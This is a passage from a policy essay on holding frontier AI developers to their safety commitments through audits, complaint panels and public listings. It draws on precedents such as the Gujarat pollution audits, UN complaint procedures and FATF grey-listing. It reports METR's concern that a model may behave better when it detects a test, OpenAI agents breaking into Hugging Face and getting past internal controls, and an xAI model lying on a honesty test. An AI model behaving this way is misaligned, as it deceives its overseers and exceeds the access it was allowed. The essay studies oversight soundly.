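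Assigning auditors by lottery would work less well with six developers and a handful of qualified auditors than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available. An auditor would expect to meet the same developers again and might want to stay on good terms with them. Learning a developer's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning is expensive. A three-year appointment that the company cannot end early would let the auditor criticize it without losing next year's fee.

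Re-checks are probably easier to adopt. If an auditor has falsified 5 of 50 findings and another team repeats 10 of the 50 at random, the chance of catching at least one false finding is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 0.69

An auditor who falsified only one finding would have a one-in-five chance of being caught, and would face that risk again in every audit. For repeat checks to work, developers would have to keep the tested version of each model and its logs. The engineers in Gujarat could return to a factory two weeks later and take another sample, but a developer may have changed its model by then.

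### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has come closest to auditing a frontier developer's safety claims. Anthropic writes a report on the risks of its own models, and METR checks its argument using material the public cannot see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, drew on an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report.

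In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several steps in the argument weak. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR was also concerned that the model might behave better when it detected a test, which would make its good results less reassuring.

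Private access changed METR's opinion in both directions. Some of Anthropic's answers led METR to drop or soften objections. But Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in one set of experiments, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers consult the review of the original. Publishing both is good practice because a review of only the revised report would have hidden how much correction the original needed.

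A second review, which METR (2026) published in May, was more critical. It covered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

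The May review shows why reviewers should assess a report separately from its conclusion. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not establish this, and anyone relying on its summary of the survey could hardly have discovered the miscount.

METR's reviews were limited in scope. METR assessed arguments that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic chose the subject, and METR did not check more generally whether the company had kept its promises. The sabotage review also relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Reviewers will not have that reassurance when they assess a model before its release or a model that the company uses only internally.

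The reviews are not guaranteed to continue, either. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

### Access to logs, systems and staff

Most outside evaluators get much less access than METR did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. An evaluator with that access can discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but can't tell whether the company saw the problem in its own tests and released the model anyway.

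After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had closer access, working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR then called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR also reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had widened its internal monitoring after outside reviewers found gaps in it.

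European regulators may get the deepest access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would cover model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Employee-level access is also a useful standard for voluntary audits, because a company cannot easily argue that a system is too sensitive for an auditor if hundreds of its engineers use it every day.

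Wider access creates a security risk, since each additional person who can reach the model weights might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor should also choose which employees to interview, since the company could leave out anyone who objected to a release.

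### The right to publish and the right to redact

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's sabotage review. The two organizations were still testing the arrangement, and METR says it wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

A company's veto over publication is harmful even if the company rarely uses it. If half of all audits would be critical and companies blocked every critical one, all the published audits would be favorable, and readers would learn nothing from another favorable one. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if it had never appeared. Anthropic also allowed publication of a review that criticized its reasoning at length.

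Companies still need to remove some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found them broadly reasonable, but reported that one of the four covered commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These are small criticisms, but they let the public know that an independent reviewer had read the redacted text and did not think it changed the conclusion.

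This method covers only what the company first put in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the other information it shared privately. A company could keep redactions to a minimum by leaving awkward material out of the draft, so auditors should also report important omissions.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can test models without depending on fees from developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects such shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare.

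The British and American institutes have tested some models before release, and a few of these arrangements have given them access to internal documents or the model's written reasoning. But Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and that outside assessments paid little attention to how companies manage risk. An institute may find that a model can help with a cyberattack without learning whether the company followed its own safety framework when deciding to release the model.

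Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, so private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain from this arrangement, but the hiring problem is real. A government institute with limited staff could repeat a random share of the private auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would require far fewer people than fully auditing every developer, and the institute would not depend on clients.

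### Levels of assurance

A company can say that an outsider has audited it whether the auditor spent a week using the public version of a model or months reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and takes less on trust.

AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. (Three of the people listed on the paper work for METR.) The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had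 deceived it in some important way.

A company that passed an AAL-1 audit might therefore still be hiding something serious. The levels also measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. Auditors might find in a high-level audit that a company's controls are poor, so a company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" without the findings would mislead its customers.

Even an accurate audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw those conclusions automatically when the conditions change. For example, an auditor might say that its findings about a test environment will lapse if the company connects that environment to a new network.

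The industry has been more cautious about outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments complement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it. This is reasonable, since an auditor who visits a few times a year cannot watch models every day. But the forum's guidance covers outside assessments of extreme risks and leaves out broader auditing, including checks on whether a company does what it has promised.

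### The auditors that the accord requires

The White House accord requires less of its auditors than Gujarat's old system did, and the old system failed.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the auditor?** | The factory | A lottery | The company |
| **Who pays?** | The factory | A central fund | The company |
| **Who qualifies?** | Teams that the regulator certifies | Teams that the regulator certifies | Not defined |
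| **What is the standard?** | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Whether controls are "operating as intended" |
| **Who receives the report?** | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| **Who re-checks the auditor's work?** | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Nobody |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't explain who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and her proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, would probably help established firms like hers. The remedies are open to debate, but her criticism is sound because anyone can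 confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

Desai also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills. Evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's internal controls and records. An auditor under the accord needs both skills, because it must judge whether safety controls work and whether the company uses them. Few organizations are likely to have both, and Fortune (2026) listed finding enough qualified auditors among the challenges facing Brundage's proposals. A company could hire two organizations to work as a team, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest.

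The standard is a bigger weakness than the shortage, because it measures a company's controls against what the company intended. If a company intends its monitoring to cover a tenth of its models' activity, and it does, the auditor could issue a favorable report without considering whether a tenth is enough. The minimum standards due in January may help, but they are internal to each company. Auditors should therefore also judge the controls against the company's public safety framework and accepted industry practice, and explain any large differences between the three.

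Sending the report to the board committee is a good start, because directors can overrule or replace executives. But directors have a duty to protect the company's value, which a damaging audit may threaten. If they receive the only copy, the public has to trust them to disclose bad news that they may have commercial reasons to withhold.

### Signs of a captured audit

A captured auditor serves the company it is supposed to examine. Outsiders can look for several warning signs:

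- The fee is too low to pay for the work, as it was in Gujarat.
- Results repeatedly fall just inside a limit. An AI equivalent would be a series of models that all score slightly below the threshold for stronger safeguards.
- The auditor helped to design the controls it is judging, or sells the company other services.
- The auditor gets much of its income from one developer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.
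- The company replaces an auditor soon after a critical finding, or staff move between the two organizations without a waiting period.
- The company announces an audit of its "safety", but the contract covers only one product or leaves out internal models.
- The report doesn't describe what the auditor was able to see. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for a standard summary of AI evaluations, treats the level and type of access to the model as something every report should state.
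- The company can block publication, and nobody outside knows that an audit is taking place.

None of these signs proves that an auditor is dishonest. Readings just under a limit, for instance, might come from factories that clean up only as much as the law requires. Duflo and colleagues could reject that explanation in Gujarat because the engineers had measured the same chimneys and found much more pollution.

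## Complaints and whistleblowers

OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of November 2026. Scheduled reviews and audits can easily miss such events, because these happen between visits and the people who know about them may work at another organization. A complaint procedure gives those people a place to take their evidence.

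A complaint is also more specific than a review. A government can respond to a UN committee's review of its prisons by talking about its new training course for guards, but when a former prisoner alleges that guards beat him on a certain night, it has to say whether they did. The complainant supplies evidence that the committee could not have gathered itself, and the committee can publish a finding without waiting for the country's next report.

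### From petition to finding

Eight of the nine core UN human rights treaties have a working procedure for individual complaints, which each state can accept or decline. The busiest belongs to the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights and has received more than 3,000 petitions. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner, 2023) describes how the committee handles these petitions.

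The victim normally files the petition. Someone else may do so if the victim has given permission or is dead, missing or in detention. The committee first decides whether the petition is admissible. To be admissible, the victim must have tried the available domestic remedies, the events must have happened after the state accepted the procedure, and the claim must have enough evidence. The committee then decides whether the state violated the treaty. It usually considers both questions together to save time, but still takes an average of four years to publish a decision.

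Schoner collected 984 petitions against 44 governments with poor human rights records. The committee found a violation in 81 percent of them and rejected 10 percent as inadmissible. Among petitions about torture, killings and other physical abuse, it decided 412 on their merits and found a violation in 398. These rates may be high partly because UN staff turn away many letters before they become registered cases, and because victims who have already been through the courts at home probably have stronger cases than most.

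The number of petitions is a poor guide to where abuse is worst. In Schoner's data, which run to 2016, the committee decided 122 cases against Belarus and none against Somalia or Chad. To use the procedure, people need to know it exists, and they often need a lawyer. As with shadow reports, a lack of complaints about an AI company would not necessarily mean that it was keeping its safety commitments.

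When the committee finds a violation, it asks the state for a remedy and a reply within 180 days. In a 2011 case, it found that Argentine officials had violated a woman's rights in how they treated her after a sexual assault, and asked Argentina to carry out a settlement the two sides had negotiated. About a year later, the government reported that it had paid her $53,000, given her a lifelong pension and a scholarship, arranged a house for her family, and disciplined the doctor who had failed to examine her properly.

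A committee member or working group then follows up. Some committees grade the state's response from A (largely satisfactory) to E (the state did the opposite of what the committee recommended). OpenGlobalRights' *Improving domestic compliance with UN treaty body decisions* reports that states reply late and stall, and that readers need to know both the UN system and its website well to find the grades. A bad grade is unlikely to embarrass a government if journalists can't find it.

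### How often states comply

*A Room Full of 'Views'* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2024) matches UN treaty bodies' published decisions on individual complaints from 1979 to 2019 with information on what states did afterwards. More than 1,400 of the decisions went against the state. States complied with 19 to 39 percent of these, depending on the counting method, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, which presents the results.

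Suppose a committee issues ten adverse decisions. States carry out two in full, carry out half of what the committee asked in four others, and ignore the remaining four. The compliance rate is 20 percent if only full compliance counts, and 40 percent if each half-completed case counts as half. Anyone who quotes a compliance rate for AI developers should therefore say how it counts partial compliance.

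The scores are based on what governments and complainants wrote to the committees, so some may be too generous and others too harsh. But these rates are more informative than most compliance rates, because the victims had usually tried and failed to get a remedy at home. A state that then provides one probably would not have done so otherwise, although a change of government could also explain it.

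Legal force alone does not determine compliance. The judgments of the two main regional human rights courts are binding, but the courts do not both achieve higher compliance than the UN committees.

| Body | Legally binding? | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Yes | 50–60% |
| UN treaty committees | No | 19–39% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Yes | 14% |

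The Inter-American Court comes last partly because its judgments require more of states. A single judgment often orders a state to pay the victims, prosecute those responsible and change its laws, and a state that does only the first two has not fully complied. The European court more often orders a payment, and a committee of governments monitors whether the state pays. The two courts also deal with different countries. These rates therefore can't show whether a state would be more likely to comply with the same order if it were legally binding, so binding force may still help.

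Compliance depends partly on how a decision is worded. Compensation is the remedy states provide most readily when a regional court orders it, and least readily when a UN committee does. OpenGlobalRights suggests that this is because most UN committees rarely name an amount. Without one, a government that wants to comply has to work out what it owes, and a reluctant government can prolong the discussion for years. States with capable, independent civil services complied more often and faster, especially where activists were free to press them. Switzerland, Uruguay and Sierra Leone were all among the best performers, so compliance isn't confined to rich countries.

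### Effects beyond the complainant

A state can compensate one victim and keep abusing others. Schoner therefore tested whether 56 repressive countries treated people better in general after the Human Rights Committee ruled against them. She used Fariss's corrected scores to compare years with different numbers of rulings, controlling for factors including war, wealth, population and the previous year's score. The long, unpredictable wait for a ruling makes the comparison more reliable because a government can't easily time its reforms to coincide with one.

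Respect for physical safety improved slightly in the year of a ruling. Filing a petition had no detectable effect, so the ruling seems to matter more than the accusation. The improvement appeared only when a lawyer or organization represented the victim, which happened in 62 percent of the rulings. Schoner argues that such organizations publicize the result. They may also choose stronger cases, which would make their publicity look more effective than it is.

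The evidence is weak because the effect was small and lost statistical significance when Schoner added measures of criticism from other sources while keeping a separate term for each country, although this also reduced the amount of data. The study supports letting outside groups help complainants, but it would be unwise to expect one finding to reform a whole company.

### Complaints against companies

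The OECD has run a system for complaints about multinational companies since 2000. About fifty governments have endorsed its guidelines on responsible business conduct, which cover subjects such as human rights, the environment and bribery. Each of these governments must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints from unions, campaign groups and affected people.

The contact point first checks that the complainant has a genuine interest in the matter, that some evidence supports the claim, and that the guidelines cover it. This is supposed to take about three months. If the complaint passes, the contact point offers mediation, which the company can refuse. It then publishes a final statement, which describes any agreement or makes recommendations. Some contact points, including the British one, also state whether the company broke the guidelines, but many don't.

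In October 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the British contact point about SOCO International, a London company exploring for oil in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The park is a World Heritage Site and home to mountain gorillas. The contact point accepted the complaint in February 2014, and the two sides entered mediation. In June SOCO promised not to drill in the park unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. The contact point published its final statement in July, nine months after the complaint.

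SOCO still finished its seismic survey of the area, as the agreement allowed, and other campaigners objected that the exception could allow it to return. But by the end of 2015, SOCO had given up the license. A documentary film and the British government's opposition had also put pressure on the company, so the mediation was only partly responsible.

Another British case went worse. Survival International, a group that defends tribal peoples, complained in 2008 about a mine that Vedanta Resources planned on the land of the Dongria Kondh in eastern India. Vedanta refused mediation. The contact point found in 2009 that the company had failed to consult the Dongria Kondh adequately, but Vedanta did not give up the mine. India's environment ministry stopped the project in 2010 by refusing permission.

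The OECD found that about half of the complaints that contact points accepted between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement, and about 36 percent led the company to change a policy. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined all 250 complaints that communities and campaign groups had filed in the system's first fifteen years, including those that contact points rejected. It found that 14 percent had brought some benefit and only 1 percent had directly improved conditions for the victims.

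Both counts can be right. If contact points accept half of all complaints and half of those end in agreement, only a quarter of complainants get an agreement, and some of those agreements will change only a document. A new complaint channel for AI should publish both figures.

Someone could already bring a complaint about an AI developer to a contact point, since the OECD's guidelines apply to technology companies too. But the contact point would compare the company's conduct with those guidelines, not with the company's safety framework, so it might not address a broken promise to test a model.

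### Protection for people inside AI companies

Outsiders can see oil exploration, but often only employees know that an AI company has skipped a safety test. For years, employees at some AI companies risked losing money if they spoke out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologized, dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former employees from their agreements not to criticize it. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

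In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. Companies have made the most progress on internal channels. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and correct violations it can substantiate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. This access is useful because staff can't report a breach if they never learn what the tests showed. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the safety group's members and makes the final decision on releases, so an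 employee who objects to a release may be complaining to the people who approved it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. But the ban on punishment protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

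SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. An employee who sent test logs to a journalist, the external auditor that the White House accord requires, or any voluntary review panel would not have this protection.

Protection is broader in the European Union, where a 2019 directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of AI Act violations. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports online.

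In the Paris declaration, governments promised confidential channels that would be open to "employees and other relevant stakeholders", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds and be concerned about "systemic risks", which might not include a missed audit deadline. Developers promised much less, only recognizing the importance of internal reporting lines that protect researchers. Because the United States did not sign, the declaration offers little to staff in San Francisco, but employees of Google DeepMind in London could use a British channel.

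### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented complaint about a developer's safety framework came from outside the company. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, to stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative.

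The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as a promise, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

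OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. It said it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability.

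The Midas Project's reading of the framework is more natural, though the text gives OpenAI some support. The cybersecurity entry uses the phrase "in conjunction with" when describing how a model might escape OpenAI's controls, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. A separate part of the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement would largely duplicate that one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also thought the wording was clear.

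OpenAI's claim about autonomy was also open to question. It admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment, yet it treated that ability as absent. By contrast, it had classed the model's hacking ability as High because it could not rule that level out. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, although this doesn't prove it could have worked without their direction.

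OpenAI also conceded in the system card that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report required under the stricter reading. The dispute therefore depended mainly on the meaning of one table. An independent panel could probably have settled that within weeks without seeing confidential records, but no such panel existed. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed.

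In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its safety work. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic had made a similar split before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary one. If companies keep their most detailed promises outside the document that the law covers, people will need another place to file complaints about those promises.

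OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, then argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that one of the models appeared to have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework. In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, alleging among other things that the company had failed to follow its own internal policies.

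The February complaint concerned an earlier model, and nobody can know whether a quick finding on it would have prevented the attack. But the disputed safeguards were meant to protect against the danger that appeared in July, when models with strong hacking skills got past the controls on OpenAI's own systems.

Gallagher describes two other disputes that a panel could have examined. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google told the Midas Project that an upgraded reasoning mode ran on a model it had already evaluated, but a release a week later suggested that the mode had been running on a new one. A panel could have decided the xAI dispute from the text of the framework,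 because it was about the scope of a rule. In Google's case, the panel would have needed to ask the company which model the mode was using.

### Designing a complaint channel for AI

Anyone with evidence of a specific breach should be able to complain, including contractors, former employees and outside groups. The UN's rule that a complaint must involve a victim would exclude most complaints about AI safety commitments, since a skipped test may not have hurt anyone yet. Groups should also be able to file on an employee's behalf, so that the company never learns who supplied the evidence.

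The panel also should not copy the UN's rule that complainants must first try every remedy in their own country. A similar rule for AI companies would make employees use the company's internal channel first, which means revealing what they know to the people they suspect. It's fairer to let employees go straight to the panel and give the company two weeks to answer before the panel makes a finding.

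A panel could promise a decision within 60 days, instead of the UN's average of four years. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, that would have meant a finding by mid-April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If some records take longer to examine, the panel could publish an interim finding on what it can already settle. It might announce in the first month that the framework requires the safeguards, and leave open whether the company had them. It should also ask the company at once to preserve the model and its logs. UN committees can similarly request urgent steps, such as delaying a deportation while they consider the case.

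If the law doesn't protect employees from retaliation, the companies have to. Each signatory could promise in its employment and severance contracts not to treat a report to the panel as a breach of confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. An employee could then enforce that promise in court, even though the safety commitment itself remains voluntary. The panel can further reduce the risk of retaliation by having the company's auditor request the disputed record as part of a large batch, so that the request doesn't identify the source.

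Screening reduces the number of weak claims the panel has to investigate. Suppose it receives 100 complaints, of which 10 are sound. A quick check of the evidence might let through 9 of the sound ones and 18 of the other 90, leaving 27 to investigate. Because this would wrongly reject one sound complaint, complainants should be able to come back with new evidence. Screeners should ask only which promise the company allegedly broke, when, and what supports the claim. They should not ask about motives, because a rival or a resentful former employee may still have relevant documents.

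Companies may be reluctant to accept a complaint procedure. When Britain accepted the complaint procedure under the UN's women's rights treaty in 2004, it called the decision an "experiment", partly because it worried about the cost to public funds. If accepting complaints is optional, the developers with the most to hide can decline, so it should be part of the commitment that every company signs.

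When the panel finds a breach, it should name a specific remedy and a deadline, such as real-time monitoring of every internal agent by 1 June. This would avoid the UN committees' mistake of leaving compensation vague.

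## What makes a finding costly when no one can punish

Suppose a panel upholds a complaint and announces that an AI developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The developer can ignore the panel unless someone else reacts, such as a prosecutor, an investor or a large customer. Most of the programs that seemed to change conduct had someone like this who could act on a finding. A skeptic could therefore argue that the penalties caused the change, and that review without them would achieve little.

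### When breaking a promise pays

On the cost account, a company weighs the cost of keeping a promise against *pL*, its expected loss from a breach. Breaking a promise can also bring in extra sales, for example when a company releases a model sooner. If *G* is the total gain from a breach, monitoring deters it when

*pL* > *G*

If a breach would bring a gain of $30 million and its discovery a loss of $100 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 30 percent to deter the breach. A 10 percent chance is therefore too low, but a 40 percent chance is enough.

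A panel that cannot punish depends on other people to impose the loss *L*. If anyone who matters to the company has only a 50 percent chance of reacting to a finding, the expected loss in the 40 percent case falls from $40 million to $20 million, and breaking the promise becomes profitable again. A panel can therefore be good at finding breaches without deterring them.

This condition leaves out several things. Some executives would keep their promises even if nobody could find out, because they think they should. Others break them by mistake. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the threat of a penalty could not have made it call them off, although it might have led the company to watch them more closely. Executives may also collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the company suffers the loss.

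The condition also leaves out harm to everyone else, because a company compares *G* with its own loss even if the breach could cost the public billions. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the state's suit against OpenAI, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

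### Who could punish in the earlier cases

| Program | Who could punish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bribery peer review | National prosecutors, especially American ones | Companies from reviewed countries probably paid fewer bribes |
| Nuclear peer review | The federal regulator and the industry's insurer | Reactors became more reliable, but the cause is unclear |
| Mine safety filings | Federal mine inspectors | Citations and injuries fell |
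| Gujarat's pollution audits | The state regulator | Auditors became more truthful and the dirtiest plants cleaned up |
| British pay gap reports | Courts, but only for failing to publish | The gap narrowed |
| UN torture committee | Voters and some courts | Respect for rights probably improved after repeated reviews |
| Responsible Care in its early years | Environmental regulators, for illegal pollution | Members improved more slowly than nonmembers |

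The anti-bribery case gives the skeptic the most support. American law covers foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, so a European company could face American prosecutors even if its own government did nothing. Siemens paid US authorities $800 million in 2008. Denler (2022), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, notes that every member of the convention has outlawed foreign bribery but only a handful have enforced the ban. Companies from member countries have a better reputation on bribery, but Denler points out that they may fear the United States rather than their own governments. The American retreat from enforcement since 2025 will test this explanation. If companies start paying more bribes while the reviews continue as before, American prosecutors probably deserved much of the credit.

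Nuclear operators faced pressure from the regulator that closed Peach Bottom, and their mutual insurer considered the industry's own ratings when it set premiums. A bad rating therefore cost a utility money even though its peers could not fine it.

But the threat of penalties from another body does not guarantee success. Chemical companies also answered to environmental regulators, and Responsible Care still failed in its early years. Much of their pollution was legal, and the program had no inspectors whose findings a regulator, insurer or customer could have used. The pay gap reports and the torture committee are harder for the skeptic to explain, because nobody could fine a British firm for a wide gap or a government for ignoring the committee. However, the evidence on torture is weaker, and British firms published their figures only because the law required it.

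### A public list that moves money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well each country meets them. It then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them, and a "black list" of countries that have not done enough and are not cooperating.

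A bank that handles payments from a grey-listed country may worry that its own regulator will scrutinize them, or that FATF will move the country to the black list. The bank can respond by asking more questions, charging more or closing accounts, even though grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transaction. The country loses money because of decisions that foreign banks make to protect themselves.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to measure this loss. A simple comparison would mislead because listed countries have weak financial systems, which might drive money away anyway. The researchers used two methods:

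1. They compared financial flows around each listing with an estimate of what would have happened without it. A machine-learning method chose which of many economic conditions to control for.
2. They looked for a sudden change at the moment FATF published its decision. A country's laws and economy seldom change overnight, so a sharp drop at that point probably comes from the listing.

Across methods, inflows of bank money and other capital fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that would be $325 million to $650 million. The drop at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Money leaving the country changed by smaller amounts and less consistently.

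Other estimates differ widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also used machine learning and found an average fall of 7.6 percent of GDP, according to the law firm White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. Part of the difference may arise because Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately excluded adjustments that banks made before the listing, during the evaluation. They also review older studies that found little effect. One found no systematic change in 38 tax havens' share of global finance, and another, covering 126 countries, found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims. Both used data that could easily miss a sudden change.

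Some evidence suggests that governments respond to listing. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. A government might pass such a law because it fears losing investment, even if the actual loss would be small. But a new law is only a change in rules, and Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results do not show that listing reduces money laundering. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance.

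Removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the damage, probably because banks are quicker to end a relationship than to rebuild one. This weakens a government's incentive to fix its laws, because the government will count only the money it expects to get back.

A finding hurts an AI company more when other organizations have their own reasons to act on it. Hospitals and banks that buy AI models could require extra security checks on any supplier that had missed a safety commitment, and remove the checks once the supplier met it. The panel would need to publish its verdicts in a standard form, because a purchasing department can't easily apply a rule to a long report of qualified criticism.

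### When factories kept their word

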